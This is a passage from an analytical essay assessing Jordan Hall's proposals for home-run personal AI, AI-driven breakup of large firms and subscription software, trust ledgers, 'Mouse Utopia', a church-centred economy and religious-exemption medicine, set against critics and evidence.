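In 2025, Hall proposed an alternative he calls intimate AI. It would run on hardware that its owner keeps at home, with a biometric lock that ties it to that person. It would learn from the owner's life and relationships and answer to nobody else.

Hall thought a personal AI was affordable because discovering a new technique takes enormous computing power, but copying it can take a thousand times less. Friends of his were already running R1, a model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek, on a large computer of their own. He also expected a personal AI to be the better product. Companies can all train on much the same public data, but only your own AI would have your personal data, so it would code better for you and make fewer mistakes. He expected people to buy it because it worked, and thought free enterprise would beat Mammon that way.

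The AI would also stand between its owner and the internet. Callers would reach the AI first, and it would screen out scams and manipulation as a spam filter does. This is probably the most practical part of the idea, given how well chatbots can now persuade people.

The most ambitious part of Hall's proposal is moral coaching. An AI can't align with a person who wants contradictory things, so it would have to help its owner work out what they value and notice when they fail to live by it. Rutt suggested adding a tool by Joe Edelman that uses "value cards" to help people state what they care about. Edelman's programme is wider than Hall's. On Rutt's *EP 325 Joe Edelman on Full-Stack AI Alignment*, he discussed aligning AI and institutions together, using richer accounts of people's values than votes or purchases provide.

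Rutt wanted to begin with a network in which each person's AI would link to the AIs of people they trust. Hall insisted on starting with the individual, because an ethical AI needs an ethical owner. He was confident that the links would follow, since ethical people naturally cooperate. He also hoped that the idealists who had joined OpenAI to build something good would leave and build this instead. He called them the proper priests of AI and said the field already has a bad priesthood.

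### Would it work?

Openly available models are good enough for the idea to be taken seriously. *Guardian Angels* puts them 6 to 12 months behind the best private ones. But if AI improves as quickly as Hall says, that delay is a serious disadvantage. If capability doubles every six months, a model that is a year behind is always four times weaker than the best, and in Hall's own example the programmer with weaker tools goes out of business. The delay matters less for screening scams, because many scammers will be using the open models too. Home hardware is a further limit. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and needs several hundred gigabytes of memory to run, which is why Hall's friends needed a large computer.

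The evidence on personal data is discouraging so far. Branwen has published millions of words and finds that GPT-5.5 Pro, a 2026 model, imitates them worse than the much smaller GPT-3 did in 2020. Branwen blames the training that turns a raw model into a polite assistant, and a finished model's inability to learn permanently from corrections. Branwen proposes continuing to train the model on its owner's new writing and having it ask questions. That may work, though Branwen runs a start-up that hopes to sell this approach. Even then, personal data such as a diary would mainly help an AI learn what its owner wants, not how to program.

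The same data would be dangerous if someone with bad intentions controlled it. The online magazine Persuasion warns that a complete dossier on someone's life could make an AI both a perfect assistant and a very effective manipulator. Keeping the dossier at home helps a great deal, but the owner may still not know what the model's original developer trained into it.

Hall's AI coach might become a companion, even though it isn't meant to be one. Tyler VanderWeele, who studies human flourishing at Harvard, argues in *Can We Remain Human in the Age of AI?* that chatbots built for companionship damage people's capacity for real relationships and that we should get rid of them. Hall told Rutt that one of the best things about his church is that its members tell him when he isn't living by his professed values, and that he listens because they share those values. If an AI took over this role, it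 would replace part of what he wants to restore.

Hall said that a passable product could exist within about 12 months. He presented this as a possibility rather than a prediction, and said that whether people would choose it was a spiritual question. The 12 months ended in February 2026, and nothing that fits his whole description seems to have appeared. In mid-2026 Branwen still found the memory features of commercial chatbots laughably simple, and on No Way Out Hall was still describing his own personal agent, Samuel, in the future tense.

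The most serious problem is that even if everybody has a loyal AI, these AIs can still lead their owners into the multipolar trap. In an arms race, a perfectly loyal adviser would tell each state to arm, and both would end up worse off. A single agent serving everyone might avoid this, but it would give its owner the kind of power Hall fears. He assumes that cooperation will follow once each AI is faithful to a decent person, but decent people can also fall into the trap when they can't be sure of each other. Rutt's plan looks safer because it builds the links between people from the start.

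## What does Hall expect AI to do to firms, work and churches?

Hall's plan for personal AI depends on people trusting each other, and in early 2026 he published three Substack essays about where that trust could come from. In "The Coming Great Transition v 2.0" he predicts that AI will break up large modern organizations. In *The Great Transition*, subtitled "The Divine Economy", he asks churches to build a replacement, and in "The Coming Great Transition: Healing and the Church" he extends the idea to medicine. In March 2026 he appeared on Deep Talks' *Jordan Hall*, an "emergency" podcast about agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out whole tasks on their own.

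### Why Hall thinks big firms will lose

In *The Great Transition*, Hall credits the success of big companies to three advantages of size rather than to better work. A chain restaurant can spread the cost of its accountants, lawyers and marketers over thousands of branches, though its food is no better than that of the place down the street. Investors find it cheaper to examine one large company than ten thousand small ones. And when somebody at McDonald's improves the drive-through, every franchise benefits, while a café owner's good idea usually helps only that café.

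He argues that AI removes all three. A founder gets a team of AI agents to handle bookkeeping and marketing at almost no cost, an investor's AI can assess a hundred small businesses at once, and improvements spread through a network of firms that share software. Large firms are slow because they still have to pass information up the hierarchy and orders back down.

The argument about speed comes from Boyd's OODA loop. A fighter observes, orients (works out what the situation means), decides and acts, then observes the result and starts again. Whoever completes the loop faster acts on the current situation while the opponent is still responding to an old one. Every stage matters, and Hall told No Way Out that having plenty of sensors doesn't help a side that can't process what they pick up.

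Suppose four people with AI agents compete with a 3,000-person firm that sells appointment software to dentists (the example and its numbers are not Hall's). Dentists complain that patients keep missing appointments. At the firm, it takes 12 weeks for support staff to log the complaint, a manager to rank it, a committee to approve a fix and engineers to build it. On the small team, whoever reads the complaint on Monday gets an AI to write a reminder feature, and dentists have it by Friday. In 48 weeks, the firm makes four such improvements and the team makes 48. If each one makes the product 2% better, the firm's product improves by 8%, while the team's becomes about 2.6 times as good. To keep up, the firm would have to improve its product by 27% each time.

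But the firm can buy the same AI. If it cuts its round to three weeks, it needs only about 6% per round, which 3,000 people might well manage because they can test many ideas at once. So Hall's argument holds only if AI helps small teams more than it helps large firms, and he doesn't show that it will. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because it is costly to negotiate a separate contract for every task. He also noted that the telephone would tend to make firms bigger by making distant staff easier to manage, and AI could do the same.

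Hall nevertheless told No Way Out that large organizations "are all going to go away". He expects people to form squads of three, five or eight, solve a problem in a few days and disband, more like special forces than the army of the 1950s. His one exception is the big AI platforms. He says the labs are competing on the premise that the winner will take 85% or more. Unless openly available models keep up, every squad would have to pay a big platform for the AI that lets it work so fast.

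Wayne Horkan, in *The Great Transition… or the Great Integration?* (2026), objects that decentralized technology has tended to centralize power. Anyone could publish on the early web, yet search became concentrated around Google and shopping around Amazon, because big networks attract more users. Small teams were beating large companies before AI, too, but large companies could buy them. Facebook bought Instagram, which had 13 employees, for $1 billion in 2012. Horkan grants that centralization isn't inevitable, and that open models, personal AI and decentralized identity systems could resist it, but thinks people would have to deliberately design and defend such systems.

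### Is subscription software dying?

Hall's most testable forecast is that the "days are numbered" for companies that sell software as a service (SaaS), programs that customers rent by subscription, such as Salesforce's customer database. A member of the Second Renaissance forum quotes the passage in *Jordan Hall & The Great Transition*.

Investors took the idea seriously. Early in 2026, Anthropic released Claude Cowork with plugins that let AI agents do legal research and manage customer records. Technology companies lost nearly $300 billion in market value within days, according to Channelwise's *The SaaSpocalypse, the lobster butler and the death of the job title* (2026). *Tech Things* reported that Salesforce was down about 28% for the year and Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira, was down nearly 53%. It also questioned whether investors were being sensible, since Cloudflare's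 shares fell too, even though nobody is going to use a chatbot to rebuild its network, which spans 330 cities.

However, Hall's forecast depends on customers leaving, and they have reasons to stay. In *Is SaaS dead now that AI can build an app*, from Startups for the Rest of Us, an investor in SaaS companies guessed that MicroConf and TinySeed, which support software start-ups, pay for about 50 subscriptions. The investor said that rebuilding and hosting 50 tools that already work would be a terrible use of their time. The investor has money at stake, but this seems right.

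Agents also cost money to run. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* describes an analyst who relied on OpenClaw, an AI assistant, and faced costs of $25 to $50 a day, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year, once Anthropic stopped covering it under a flat subscription. The analyst was a heavy user, and prices may fall, but this is far more than the "cents" that one forum member expected software to cost.

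Another member, who studies AI and teaches, replied to Hall in the forum thread that large customers pay for security, audits and reliable storage as well as the program, and that few would expose decades of customer records to an experimental agent. The member conceded that people who make spreadsheets from those records should start looking for other work. Hall's forecast therefore looks strongest for simple tools that hold little data. He gave no date for the rest of the forecast, so it can't yet be proved wrong.

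### What holds the squads together?

Hall's answer is *pistis*, Greek for faith or trust. Horkan summarizes it as trust that people build by proving reliable and sharing commitments. For example, you might give a neighbour your house keys without a contract because she has returned everything she borrowed for ten years. Hall calls pistis "the only mechanism that enables scalable coordination without centralized control".

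"Only" is too strong. A baker can buy flour from farmers she will never meet because everyone uses prices to decide what to grow and what to buy. The internet's shared protocols, which the founders of Game B took as a model, also coordinate strangers. Hall could reply that markets depend on courts and police, which are centralized, but a church member who lends $10,000 to another member may also need a court.

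Trust among people who know each other is also hard to extend to strangers. Hall's solution, he told No Way Out, is that everyone will become a "walking ledger" of how well they work with others. Your AI agent would read other people's records, show them yours and bring you invitations to join projects. He expects this to reward reliable people and expose middle managers who are only good at looking busy.

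People learn to game any measure that their income depends on, though, as the trade in fake online reviews shows. Horkan's objection about centralization also applies especially here, because somebody has to decide what goes into the ledger and settle disputes about it. Whoever does that will have a great deal of say over who gets work. Hall can't easily dismiss this worry, because he said on the same podcast that network effects left the world with one Facebook and one Amazon.

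Matthew Pirkowski raises a different difficulty in "Nearly Reasonable: AI and the Existential Limits of Analytic Control", a reply to Hall that Horkan quotes. He argues that a model may give people partial control over something complex without being able to replace it, and that this gap is wider for more complex things. For example, a record of someone's work may predict whether they meet deadlines but not whether they will stand by you when the project fails.

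Hall has reason to agree with this, since his case against Game A rests on the same distinction between complicated and complex things. But it is hard to reconcile with his ledger and with his belief that one strategy is best in every environment. Horkan thinks trust matters more when models fail, so he and Hall disagree mainly about who will end up controlling that trust.

### Superpowered nodes and Mouse Utopia

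Hall expects people to divide into two groups. One group, the "superpowered nodes", uses AI to do work that once took whole departments. He told No Way Out that an elite software engineer with AI is probably 10 to 50 times as productive as an equally good one without it, and can also do respectable work in fields such as physics or real estate. He therefore favours the "coherent generalist", who is good at several things, over the narrow specialist.

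In Hall's view, AI alone doesn't make anyone superpowered, and the people who gain from it are those who can tell when it is wrong. He calls chatbots the best "bullshitters" ever and says people have put hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars into business plans that were nonsense from the start.

He expects most of the others to choose comfort and passivity, and he calls their future "Mouse Utopia" after an experiment by John B. Calhoun at the US National Institute of Mental Health. In 1968 Calhoun put four pairs of mice in a pen called Universe 25, with unlimited food and water, no predators and nest boxes for more than 3,000 mice. The population grew quickly and peaked at about 2,200. By then many mothers were neglecting or attacking their young, and some males, whom Calhoun called "the beautiful ones", did little except eat, sleep and groom themselves. Births stopped, and the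 last mice died in 1973.

The experiment gives Hall little support. The mice had plenty of food, but they were also crowded and couldn't leave, and Calhoun didn't compare them with mice that had as much food and more room. He blamed the crowding, which left too many mice competing for too few social roles. Horkan also attributes the collapse to the breakdown of social roles and warns against treating human societies like mice. The findings on crowding don't apply straightforwardly to people either, since the psychologist Jonathan Freedman found little harm when he packed volunteers into small rooms in the 1970s.

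Hall has better evidence in obesity, which he discussed on No Way Out. For most of history, scarcity limited how much people ate. When food became cheap, they had to limit themselves, and many found that hard. Endless AI entertainment might present the same difficulty. He was less careful when he said falling birth rates might extinguish humanity in two generations. If women averaged one child each, every generation would be about half the size of the last, so the second would be a quarter of today's, a huge drop that would still leave a great many people.

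A critic in the forum thread objects that Hall turns a prediction into a moral judgement, in which the capable enter the Kingdom and everyone else has failed. The critic points out that illness, disability and caring for relatives can hold people back. Another member asks how Hall should reword an unkind prediction if it is likely to be true. But the problem goes beyond wording, because telling people to choose agency over comfort can help those who have the choice, but not somebody who spends every day caring for a sick parent.

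Hall told No Way Out that electricians could do well for five to seven years by wiring data centres, though he warned that too many may pursue this work. He also said that almost anyone could now learn to help local businesses adopt AI.

### An economy built around churches

Hall used the phrase "the divine economy" with "tongue in cheek" on Patient Kingdom's *Jordan Hall*, before the 2026 essays. He meant an economy in which people follow their calling instead of going where the market pays most or where a bureaucrat sends them. *The Great Transition* proposes it seriously, with three parts: free or nearly free, open-source AI that runs the business side of a small firm, a network of people who help each other discover their vocations, and a way of matching investors with businesses.

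Hall imagines a 25-year-old church member who starts a window-washing business. The AI that keeps his accounts also produces what Hall calls trace data, a running record of the firm's performance. After 18 months, the record shows growing revenue, loyal customers and controlled costs. An investor's AI finds the record, the church describes his character to the investor, and the investor puts in the $10,000 he needs to expand.

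Hall rejects a commercial platform because its owners would eventually profit by extracting rent and data from users. He says churches already have trust and shared norms, and they plan over decades instead of quarters. Their elders could also notice when a member was in trouble. In 2025 he used "church" for any group bound by a shared highest value. He now means Christian churches, and members of the network must commit to furthering God's purposes.

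The forum critic accepts that AI may help small firms but sees no reason why they should gather around churches, since worker cooperatives or city-owned enterprises could use the same technology. A defender replied that Hall is promoting his own vision and needn't argue for everyone else's. That is fair, but Hall does claim that the Church is the right anchor, and his argument against platforms doesn't apply to cooperatives, whose users are also the owners. His essay opens by praising the local credit union, a lender that its members own and that doesn't require them to share a creed.

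The critic also says the plan leaves out anyone who isn't entrepreneurial, highly skilled or suitably religious. This is partly unfair, because Hall says the tools are for an average entrepreneur, and he wants the network to help ordinary workers find jobs and become owners. But the religious condition is a real barrier, and the people least able to work get little from a system that rewards business records. One member found it ironic that a Christian plan favours the capable, since early Christianity sided with the poor. Hall did not reply in the thread.

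Hall expects trust within churches to reduce fraud, but swindlers seek out congregations because members trust each other. The Baptist Foundation of Arizona, for example, collapsed in 1999 owing about 11,000 investors more than $500 million. Cheap AI would also make it easier for everyone else to start washing windows, which could push prices down until the young man couldn't repay his investor. Hall acknowledged to No Way Out that supply doesn't always create demand, giving Beanie Babies as an example. And if chatbots produce such convincing nonsense, a skilled window cleaner may not notice when the AI gets his taxes wrong.

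Hall compares Google's 190,000 employees with 230 million people working together to build the Kingdom. This raises the same trust problem on a larger scale. Members of one congregation may know each other well, but the 230 million belong to churches that disagree about a great deal. A reader commenting beneath the essay asks which church is "the Church".

### Medicine under religious-freedom law

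The forum critic also describes Hall's plan for medicine in *Jordan Hall & The Great Transition*. By this account, Hall argues that the rules regulators wrote for mass-produced drugs fit badly with treatments made for one patient. He wants churches to open "Christian Healing Sanctuaries" that would give members experimental treatments without the usual approval. The sanctuaries would rely on the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, which stops the federal government from substantially burdening religious practice unless it has a compelling reason and no less restrictive way to act on it.

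In 2006 the Supreme Court sided with a small church whose members drink a hallucinogenic tea as a sacrament. But a gene therapy isn't obviously an act of worship, and protecting patients is a strong reason to regulate. The federal act also doesn't bind the states, which license doctors. In 2023 a federal jury convicted a Florida family who had sold bleach as a miracle cure through what they called a church. Hall's sanctuaries might offer far better medicine, but to tell the difference a court would need the kind of evidence that regulators ask for.

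The critic thinks the sanctuaries would be legally unaccountable and would keep the most advanced care for insiders. The first charge goes too far, since a defence against federal regulators wouldn't normally stop an injured patient from suing. The second depends on the treatments working, because if they don't, the insiders are the ones at risk.

Hall is right that personalized medicine needs different rules, but regulators can adopt them without a religious exemption. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing therapy designed for him alone, after the US Food and Drug Administration cleared it in about a week.
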